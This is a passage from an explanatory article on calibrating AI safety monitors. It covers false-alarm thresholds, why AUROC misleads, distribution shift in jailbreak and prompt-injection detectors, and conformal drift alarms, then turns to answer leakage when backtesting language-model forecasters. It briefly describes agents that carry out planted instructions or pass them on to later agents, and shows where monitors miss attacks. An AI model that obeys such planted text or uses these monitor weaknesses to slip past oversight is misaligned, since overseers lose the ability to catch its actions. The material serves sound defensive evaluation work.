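With 20 harmless cases, a measured rate of 5% means one alarm, so r is 2 and the expected rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 100 cases the expected rate is 6/101, or 5.9%, and with 1,000 it is 51/1,001, or 5.1%. The expected rate exceeds the measured rate p by (1 − p)/(m + 1), so the gap shrinks quickly as cases are added.

The hypothetical company had 2,000 harmless test transcripts, 100 of which scored above its new threshold. Of fresh transcripts of the same kind, 101/2,001, or 5.05%, would be expected to score above it. Threshold overfitting therefore accounts for almost none of the gap between the published 5% and the 8% the company would have had in use, and look-ahead bias accounts for nearly all of it.

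The remaining bias is easy to remove. With 20 harmless cases, every threshold between the second-highest score and the highest gives one alarm, and a developer who wants to catch as much harm as possible takes the lowest of them. Raising the threshold to the highest score gives an expected rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. With m harmless cases, the developer should set the threshold at the r-th highest score, using the largest r for which r/(m + 1) is within the budget. With 1,000 cases and a 5% budget, that is the 50th-highest score instead of the 51st. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to a model's outputs, uses the same correction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that its guarantee holds on average for a calibration set of any size.

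### How many cases it takes to certify a budget

An operator has only one calibration set, so an average over many possible sets is limited comfort. For a given threshold, the true false-alarm rate is a fixed number that nobody knows. Over repeated calibration sets, it follows a Beta distribution:

true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

To see why, replace each calibration score with the share of all harmless cases that score higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the r-th smallest of m shares has a Beta(r, m + 1 − r) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(m + 2) when r/(m + 1) equals the budget α. For a 5% budget, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.7 with 1,000.

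Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes. That seems right for a 5% budget, but for a 1% budget the standard deviation with 1,000 cases is 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the budget. Chance has a larger effect with smaller sets. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set one group of thresholds on 200 harmless prompts with a target of 5%, and calculated that chance alone could plausibly produce a measured rate of about 9% on new prompts.

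Neyman–Pearson classification aims to minimise one kind of error while keeping the other under a limit with high confidence. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, half of them harmless on average. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The true rate was within 5% for only about half of these thresholds. Using five-fold cross-validation to estimate the rate made no real difference.

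To be 95% confident, the developer needs a stricter threshold. The strictest one that m harmless cases can supply is the highest of their scores. This still breaks the budget if none of the m cases came from the top-scoring share α of all harmless cases, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. The requirement is therefore

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

A 5% budget needs 59 independent harmless cases, a 1% budget needs 299, and a 0.1% budget needs 2,995. With 58 cases, this method cannot certify 5% at all, however good the monitor is. (Tong, Feng and Li also give the requirements for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and a 5% budget at 90% confidence, but they print the two the wrong way round. They should be 29 and 45.)

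A developer with more cases can afford a lower threshold. The true rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than r of the calibration cases come from that top share α. The number that do is binomial, so

Pr(true rate > α) = Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to r − 1.

The developer picks the largest r that keeps this probability at or below 5%. Gao notes that ties between scores only make the bound more conservative, as long as the alarm goes off only when a score is strictly above the threshold. For a 5% budget, the formula gives these results:

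| Harmless calibration cases | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% when the measured rate is 5% | Most calibration alarms that still certify 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | None possible |
| 100 | 62% | 1 |
| 200 | 58% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 38 |

The extra caution means missing more harmful cases. In Tong, Feng and Li's simulation, harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. On those curves, a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% catches 64% of harmful cases. A certified threshold based on 1,000 harmless cases catches about 59% on average. One based on 59 harmless cases, the minimum needed for the guarantee, catches only about 40%, so the minimum is often too small for a useful monitor.

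The 59 cases must be independent, and Gao points out that repeated measurements from one task are not independent samples. Sixty steps from three agent tasks are closer to three cases than to sixty. The guarantee also does not cover new kinds of data, on which a certified threshold can fail badly.

The same formula works for misses, with the roles of harmful and harmless cases reversed. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses at most 5% of harmful cases, a developer needs at least 59 harmful cases to set the threshold, and harmful cases are usually scarce. Tong, Feng and Li applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a killing. They used half of the 60 to train the model, which left 30 for setting the threshold. The best they could suggest was a limit of 20% on missed killings, with 90% confidence, for users willing to accept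 false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give an example with 181 lung cancer patients, of whom 31 had the rarer type. Certifying a 5% error rate for that type would take 59 held-back patients who had it, almost twice as many as the dataset contains. They instead assume that the measurements follow bell curves and calculate the threshold from the fitted curves. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee then depends on the shape of the extreme tail, and a small dataset has almost no cases there to check it against.

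### Does AUROC avoid the problem?

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which rules out threshold overfitting if the monitor is already fixed. But an operator has to run the monitor at some threshold and needs to know how much harm it will catch there. The AUROC gives little information about this when the operator can tolerate only a low false-alarm rate.

The AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Let d be the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of α. At lower false-alarm rates the monitor catches at most d, and at higher ones it catches at most everything. So the AUROC is at most αd + (1 − α), which rearranges to

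d ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α.

If a monitor's false-positive rate is limited to 5%, it can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still catch nothing. An AUROC of 0.98 guarantees a detection rate of at least 60%, and guaranteeing at least 90% requires an AUROC of 0.995. If the limit is 1%, even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 could catch nothing.

Real detectors can come close to the worst case. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on 500 jailbreak prompts that each ended in an optimised string of text. With Llama-3 as the protected model, the AUROC was 0.918, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the detector caught only one of the 500 prompts. Most jailbreaks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but lower than the few highest-scoring harmless prompts, which determined the threshold.

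With Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% of these jailbreaks at a measured false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The harmless test set had 500 prompts, so these rates mean 27 and 38 false alarms, a difference of only 11 prompts. A tester who adjusted the threshold after seeing the results could therefore report almost any detection rate while barely changing the false-alarm rate. Detection jumps so sharply partly because the 500 jailbreaks all make the same underlying request and their scores bunch together. But when Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 jailbreaks with different requests and the same type of ending, the detector still caught only 11% at the 5% threshold.

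Ranking monitors by AUROC can also favour the wrong one. In the same tests, the combination of detector and protected model with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught an average of 17% of jailbreaks at a 1% budget. Another detector on the same model had an AUROC of 0.938 and caught 42%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that learn only from safe examples. On Ministral 8B, the paper's own method had an AUROC of 0.914 and caught 67.5% of unsafe cases at 5% false alarms, while an older method with an AUROC of 0.829 caught 69.4%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that the models best at ranking prompts were not always the best at low false-alarm rates.

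AUROC is still useful early in development, when nobody has settled on a budget. It shows whether the scores contain any signal worth setting a threshold on.

### When test labels may set the threshold

Some researchers openly choose the threshold on the test data. Chen and colleagues did this for their detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, and state that they did not calibrate the threshold separately. They had about 41,000 safe examples held back from training, so the expected false-alarm rate on new examples of the same kind would be within a hundredth of a percentage point of 5%. The detection rates would have been nearly identical if they had set the threshold on a separate sample of that size.

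Choosing the threshold on the test data is legitimate if the researchers present the result as an upper limit on what the monitor could catch if someone knew the right threshold. An upper limit is most useful for ruling monitors out. On the model Gemma 4 26B, one of Chen and colleagues' two methods caught only 26% of unsafe cases at 5% false alarms, even with the threshold chosen on the evaluation data. A threshold set in advance can't be expected to catch more without raising more false alarms. With a small test set, though, luck inflates the upper limit, sometimes well above anything achievable.

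A monitor whose threshold was fitted to the test data has an advantage over one whose threshold was fixed beforehand, so comparisons between them need care. Both kinds of figure can appear in one paper. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* fixes one threshold on validation data and applies it to every test, so those figures describe a detector that could have been deployed. For its results at low false-alarm rates, it instead reads the detection rate off the ROC curve, which in effect sets the threshold on the test data. Those figures describe how well the scores separate attacks from harmless inputs.

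Choosing a threshold on data called a "test set" can be legitimate if the detector is then evaluated on different data. *DACTYL* (2025) sets thresholds for a detector of AI-written student essays on a labelled "test set", but this serves as a calibration set because the detector is then scored on essays from another source. The paper rules out setting thresholds on those essays because teachers and developers would be unlikely to have the labels in practice.

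The hypothetical company could still publish its 90% at 5% as an upper limit, alongside the results for 70, the threshold it actually had in July.

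## Does a threshold keep its false-alarm rate in use?

A threshold's false-alarm rate can change once the monitor goes live, even if the developer set the threshold on separate data and tested it honestly. The hypothetical company set its June threshold of 70 before any summer transcript existed, but 8% of the harmless summer transcripts triggered an alarm, more than the 5% the team wanted.

Gao distinguishes three requirements for a working alarm. The developer needs enough independent harmless cases to set the threshold. The scores must separate harmful from harmless cases at that threshold, not only on average. And the calibration cases must resemble those the monitor will be used on. Meeting one requirement doesn't help with the others. For example, more calibration data make the threshold more precise, but they can't improve a weak score or make earlier traffic resemble later traffic.

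### Four settings, and where each one failed

Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, monitors that read only the text available at the same moment, and monitors that combined the two. Gao set the thresholds using only calibration cases, to keep false alarms within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The table gives the results for the combined monitors.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Detection / false alarms, 5% budget | Detection / false alarms, 10% budget |
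|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will carry out a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | A web agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench did not meet the first requirement because it had only 23 harmless cases. Under the sample-size rule from the previous section, certifying a threshold takes at least 59 harmless cases for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget. Without a certified threshold, Gao's monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao did not report the resulting 0% false-alarm rate as a success.

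In the first two settings, the thresholds kept to their false-alarm budgets, but neither monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao required at both budgets. Models Under Pressure had only 69 harmless cases, so its 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score, which partly explains why that monitor flagged so few cases. LASR had plenty of cases, but its activation monitor caught only 75% of the harmful ones even when Gao dropped the safety margin and used a plain 5% threshold. The main problem there was that the scores didn't separate harmful from harmless cases well enough. At the 5% budget, adding activations to the text-only monitors raised detection from 38% to 64% in one setting and from 61% to 72% in the other.

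Gao also trained a LASR monitor specifically to separate cases at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This is another case in which the monitor with the lower AUROC performed better at the chosen budget, but it is weak evidence for the training method. Gao had already looked at the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget cut detection from 72% to 57%.

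AgentDojo did not meet the third requirement. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% with the activation monitor (14 of 75 harmless cases) and 20.0% with the other two monitors. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Although the code and thresholds stayed the same, the test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the monitor.

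A secondary AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. It also raised no false alarms at that budget, and at the 10% budget it caught 4 harmful cases. Its AUROC measures how well it ranks single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases of ten attempts each. Gao had required at least 40 harmful cases and so classed the test as too small. Zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, which would still be useless for most purposes.

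An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program, where both of its false alarms occurred.

### Alarms accumulate over a task

A 5% false-alarm rate per step can mean a much higher rate per task, as in Gao's figure of 64% for twenty steps. For ten independent steps, the rate per task is 40%. Steps of the same task are rarely independent, though, so the rate for ten steps could be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. A test that reports only the rate per step therefore leaves the rate per task unknown, however many steps it covers. If people review whole tasks, the rate per task determines their workload.

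To control the false-alarm rate per task, a developer can record the highest score from each harmless calibration task and set the threshold on those maxima. This works because an alarm goes off somewhere in a task exactly when the task's highest score exceeds the threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that score each of an agent's actions to predict whether its task will succeed. The method works however strongly the steps depend on one another, but each task counts as only one calibration case.

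Longer tasks raise the false-alarm rate per task even when the individual steps are no different. If a threshold gives false alarms on 5% of ten-step tasks and the steps are independent, it will give them on 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of twenty-step tasks.

Retries have a similar effect. In Gao's main AgentDojo test, which allowed up to ten attempts per case, the text-only monitor caught 2 of 38 harmful cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. With one attempt per case, the monitor caught 5 of 14. More attempts give harmless cases more chances to reach a high score, which raises the threshold. Gao made this comparison afterwards and on few cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is still a good reason not to apply a threshold set for one retry policy to another.

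### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured what happens when the calibration prompts are tidier than real ones. They tested five detectors of jailbreaks on four chat models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, looks for improbable text. The researchers set each threshold for 5% false alarms using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real users had typed. These are the false-alarm rates they found:

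| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 false-alarm rates are over budget, and 16 are above about 9%, the highest rate that chance could explain. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of 20 are also over budget.

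The small size of the calibration set did not cause the high false-alarm rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts, so the threshold set on them was too low. For MTK and the linear probe, this is probably partly because both already use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

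Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts largely corrected the false-alarm rate but sharply reduced detection. MTK's false-alarm rates, for instance, fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Averaged over twelve kinds of attack, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, and GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral.

These detectors reached the higher detection rates only by flagging 16% to 30% of real users' harmless prompts, which is above the 5% limit, so it would be a little misleading to blame recalibration for the drop in detection. A paper that reported detection at the Dolly threshold alongside the false-alarm rate on Dolly would combine two figures that no operator could achieve at the same time.

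### A shifted threshold or a collapsed ranking

Suppose all the hypothetical monitor's scores rise by 10 points in the autumn, for harmful and harmless transcripts alike. Moving the threshold from 70 to 80 restores both rates exactly. Suppose instead that harmless transcripts start to score as high as harmful ones. The company can still get back to 5% false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor will catch little harm, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem threshold shift and the second ranking collapse.

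In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) trained probes on one language model and transferred them to another without new labels. With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in one dataset, a transferred probe flagged 31% of the safe prompts in another. A probe trained directly on the second model flagged 27%, so most of the excess came from the change of text rather than the change of model. Alpman and Altun then set the threshold on half of the new dataset's 250 safe prompts and measured false alarms on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. The false-alarm rate returned to about 5%, and the transferred probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the probe trained directly.

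Alpman and Altun point out that recalibration would have returned the false-alarm rate to 5% for any score, even a randomly generated one. After recalibration, only the detection rate can distinguish a good monitor from a bad one, and a transferred probe that they had trained in a different way caught just 51%.

Zhang and colleagues found that their probes became poor at separating harmful cases from harmless ones when moved to a different benchmark. The probes read the internal states of two models that take images as well as text, and the researchers moved them in each direction between two safety benchmarks. The old thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 1.7% to 13.6% in one direction and 55.0% to 79.5% in the other. Recalibration necessarily brought all the rates close to the target, at 4.2% to 5.1%, because the same harmless examples set the threshold and measured the rate. But the AUROC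 was only 0.48 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. The recalibrated probes caught 6% to 14% of harmful cases, while random alarms at that rate would catch about 5%. Choosing the threshold using the test labels raised the catch rate only to 7% to 15%.

For comparison, probes trained on the target benchmark caught 34% to 89%. The top of that range is inflated because it comes from splits in which the same photograph could appear in both training and test data. With no shared photographs, those probes caught 30% to 41%. The benchmarks also help explain the collapse, because in both of them a probe could predict the label from the image alone. A probe trained on one benchmark had therefore learned about that benchmark's photographs.

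An operator could easily confuse a change in the false-alarm rate with a collapse in the monitor's ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones. Recalibrating the threshold requires only harmless cases, which are plentiful, and restores the false-alarm rate even if the ranking has collapsed. To check whether the monitor still works, the operator needs harmful cases from the new setting, which are usually scarce.

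The guardrail in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* flags an AI agent's reply when it resembles text the agent has retrieved. At its default threshold, the guardrail caught 11 of one model's 19 replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, but it also flagged 70 of that model's 192 harmless replies. A stricter threshold produced no false alarms in calibration but had a 7.8% false-alarm rate on new templates, and it caught only one of the 19. The guardrail measures copying, but users often ask for text to be copied. At the default threshold, it flagged all 30 of the model's harmless replies that correctly reproduced a requested text.

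The same paper found that the code behind the published figures for 21 versions of this guardrail had estimated the rates by drawing straight lines between points on a curve, rather than by counting alarms. One version had a published false-alarm rate of 50.0% but had actually flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

Fixing a monitor's ranking requires changing the scores themselves, which can make the monitor worse at detecting other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's reference examples with ones resembling a kind of attack it had been missing. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted attack from 44% to 32% and average detection of the others from 47% to 10%.

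### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold with a proven limit on false alarms. The simplest one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* treats each complete output as one case and counts a false alarm if any step of a harmless output triggers the monitor, so it already accounts for the chance of a false alarm accumulating over steps. It sets the threshold with the small correction from the previous section, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the chosen limit on average.

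A stricter version gives a high-confidence guarantee, like the certified thresholds described earlier. Both versions stayed within their limits in tests on mathematical solutions and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies. One version of *E-valuator* exceeded its limit for one model at the 5% and 10% budgets.

These guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the cases in use are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. A case from next month must be no different in kind from one in the calibration set. The guarantees therefore assume that Gao's third requirement is met. If a conformal threshold were calibrated on Dolly, its guarantee would hold for more prompts like Dolly's but would not cover ToxicChat.

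### Can a monitor detect that its data have changed?

If the guarantee depends on the data staying the same, an operator would like a warning when they change. *WATCH* (2025) describes a standard tool for this, the conformal test martingale, along with a weighted version for AI systems in use. It works by imaginary betting. Each new score gets a rank p between 0 and 1 according to how it compares with earlier scores, with a small p for an unusually high score. If the scores are exchangeable, all values of p are equally likely. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and after each score multiplies it by

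ε p^(ε − 1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, while a p of 1 halves it. The factor averages exactly 1 when all values of p are equally likely, so the bet is fair. A long run of surprising scores makes the bettor rich.

The alarm goes off when the bettor's wealth reaches 20. If the chance of this ever happening is q and the bettor stops at that point, the expected wealth is at least 20q. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, so q is at most 5%. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the run is and however often the operator checks. Methods with this property are called anytime-valid.

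Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested such a monitor on real data. The monitor tracked a system that continually corrects forecasts of things like electricity use, road traffic and weather, so the study is about statistical monitoring, not AI misbehaviour. On artificial data that met the assumption, the alarm went off in at most 1 of 60 runs. On untampered real data, it went off in 135 of 135 runs, where the guarantee would have allowed about 7. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes in things like traffic or weather, but the alarm also went off in 60 of 60 runs when Han and Qu ran the full system on artificial data with no changes in it.

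Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, traced the alarms to the system itself. In the artificial data, the main cause was a noise estimate that was still settling after the start. Holding that estimate fixed cut the alarms to between 1 and 3 of 60 runs, but did not reduce them in the real data. An important cause there was overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them, and their errors are nearly the same. In a controlled simulation, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee. On real data, the same thinning reduced the share of score sequences with an alarm from about 65% to 4%.

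Monitors for AI agents could well have this problem. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript after every step scores almost the same text each time, so successive scores will be similar for reasons unrelated to any change in the agent. Giving the betting test one score per task would avoid that particular overlap.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm of this type for agents that use tools. The developer fixes the threshold before deployment and can check the alarm after any tool call. Its limit on false alarms holds only while the agent's risk stays acceptable, which is again a condition on the data that the method does not ensure.

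False alarms do more harm when they trigger an automatic response. In Han and Qu's weather data, alarms kept resetting the forecasting system during a brief disturbance. In all six runs with two of the three forecasting models, the errors grew so large that a safety limit ended the run.

### Thresholds that update themselves

Another option is to let the threshold follow the data. Han and Qu mention adaptive conformal methods, which adjust continually as outcomes arrive. A simple version for a 5% budget raises the threshold by 0.95γ after a harmless case that set off an alarm, and lowers it by 0.05γ after a harmless case that did not, where γ is a step size. These movements balance when one harmless case in 20 sets off an alarm. Adding them up over T harmless cases gives

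average false-alarm rate − 5% = (final threshold − first threshold) / (γT).

If scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold can't move far outside that range, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of scores, exchangeable or not. But it applies only to the long-run average, so there could still be weeks with no false alarms followed by a day with very many.

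The method also requires someone to find out, after every case, whether it was harmless, but companies usually check only the cases that the monitor flags. An operator might assume that harm is rare and treat all traffic as harmless. But then a wave of harmful cases would push the threshold up until only 5% of all traffic set off an alarm, and the monitor would adjust to the increase in harm it was meant to detect.

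Han and colleagues observed a similar effect in forecasting. After a lasting change in the data, the adaptive system adjusted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, so a monitor tracking those errors had little to detect. The errors of the original, unadjusted model stayed high. An operator who uses a self-updating threshold could therefore keep running the original threshold alongside it, and investigate when the two start to give different results.

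## Can a model's forecasting skill be tested on past events?

Researchers can test a language model's forecasting skill on past events, but only if the model has no information about the outcomes. This is harder than testing a monitor fairly, because the hypothetical company could rerun its monitor as it stood on 1 July, but nobody can remove what a language model has learned about the months since. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by a company that builds AI forecasters, points out that nobody backtests human traders, for the same reason. The alternative is to ask about future events, which can mean waiting months for each result.

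Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask AI agents 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. One is whether the first official estimate of Britain's economic growth from April to June will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The new estimate comes out on 13 August, so a forecaster on 1 July has to rely on indirect evidence. If the test is run in October, the answer could leak in three ways: the model's training data may include it, a search may return a page written after 13 August, or the question itself may reveal it.

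### Answers in the training data

The clearest evidence that training leaks later information into a model's forecasts comes from events nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the opening of 1,000 companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information available by the date of the call. In 6.8% of its answers, the model mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not exist yet. The instruction to ignore later information reduced the leak but did not stop it, since the figure without it was 12.2%.

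Most leaks are harder to spot than that. The model mentioned a pandemic, a disease outbreak or supply chains in 26.6% of its answers about 2020, compared with 19.7% of its answers about 2019, which it based on calls from 2018. A reader would probably take a warning about supply chains in a 2019 forecast for good judgement.

Sarkar and Vafa's second test used elections to the US House of Representatives. They write an outcome as the part that earlier information can predict, plus an error that it cannot:

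outcome = predictable part + ε.

A forecast made without knowledge of the outcome cannot be correlated with ε, the unpredictable part of that outcome. The winner of a very close election depends almost entirely on ε, so such a forecast should be right about half the time. Llama 2 picked the winner in 70% to 80% of races, even those with margins between 0.5% and 2%. If those close races really were toss-ups, this suggests that the model had memorized results. A model that fails to predict close elections may still have memorized other outcomes.

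Some researchers remove names and dates from the text to keep the model from recognizing the company. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from excerpts of earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. It identified 61% when they also removed product names.

A simpler precaution is to ask only about events after the training cutoff, but developers' stated cutoffs are not always reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 for the date of the 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It replied that it knew of no meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that the correct date might have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

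Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured when models' knowledge ends. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public that month. They estimated the first month in which each model's accuracy had dropped and settled at a lower level.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level | Middle 90% of resampled estimates |
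|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

The two OpenAI models seem to have been trained on some facts from after their stated cutoffs. A cutoff can also mean different things. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge but July 2025 as the end of the training data. A tester who relied on the first date could include five months of events covered in that data. Even the measured dates are not strict limits, because a model's training data may contain individual facts from later months.

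Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the model's stated cutoff, or using its release date, which is a firm upper limit as long as nobody updates the model afterwards. The instructions a company adds to its chatbot can still leak later facts. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

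### Pages from the future

A forecasting agent usually searches the web, and testers often limit the search to pages dated before the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched for pages dated before each question opened and fetched about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

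With Google's date filter, 71% of the questions had at least one page containing major later information, and 41% had a page that gave the answer directly. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

El Lahib and colleagues found four causes:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile launches dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
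- **Related articles.** A 2016 article about North Korea had a link beside it to news of a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a model could infer that there had not been one.

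The researchers then measured how the leaks affected forecasts, using 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page gave the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only clean pages, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With only the pages that contained strong hints or the answer, its score was 0.108 (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). This difference overstates the effect of leaks on an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions with a known leak and gave the model the leaking pages without the dozens of clean pages that a search would also return.

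*ForecastGym* (2026) makes a more natural comparison by saving search results while 60 questions were still open, then repeating the searches after the outcomes were known. The table shows the results for three commercial search services with their date filters on.

| Search | Questions on which the results revealed the answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
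| Afterwards, Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Afterwards, Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Afterwards, Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row comes mostly from answers that were already public or from mistakes by the model that checked for leaks. The improvement with Serper was not statistically significant, but the other two improvements were. A developer who used Exa for a backtest would have reported an error about a third of its true size.

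Search results can leak information about later events even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Search engines rank old pages using newer data, so the order of the results can suggest what later became important.

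### Questions that reveal their own answers

Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Backtests can give away answers in the same way. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021, but a model given it in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

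This happens whenever one answer can be confirmed earlier than the other. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only as a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test had resolved early this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a model that knew they had already resolved. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test, but this excludes many long-range questions.

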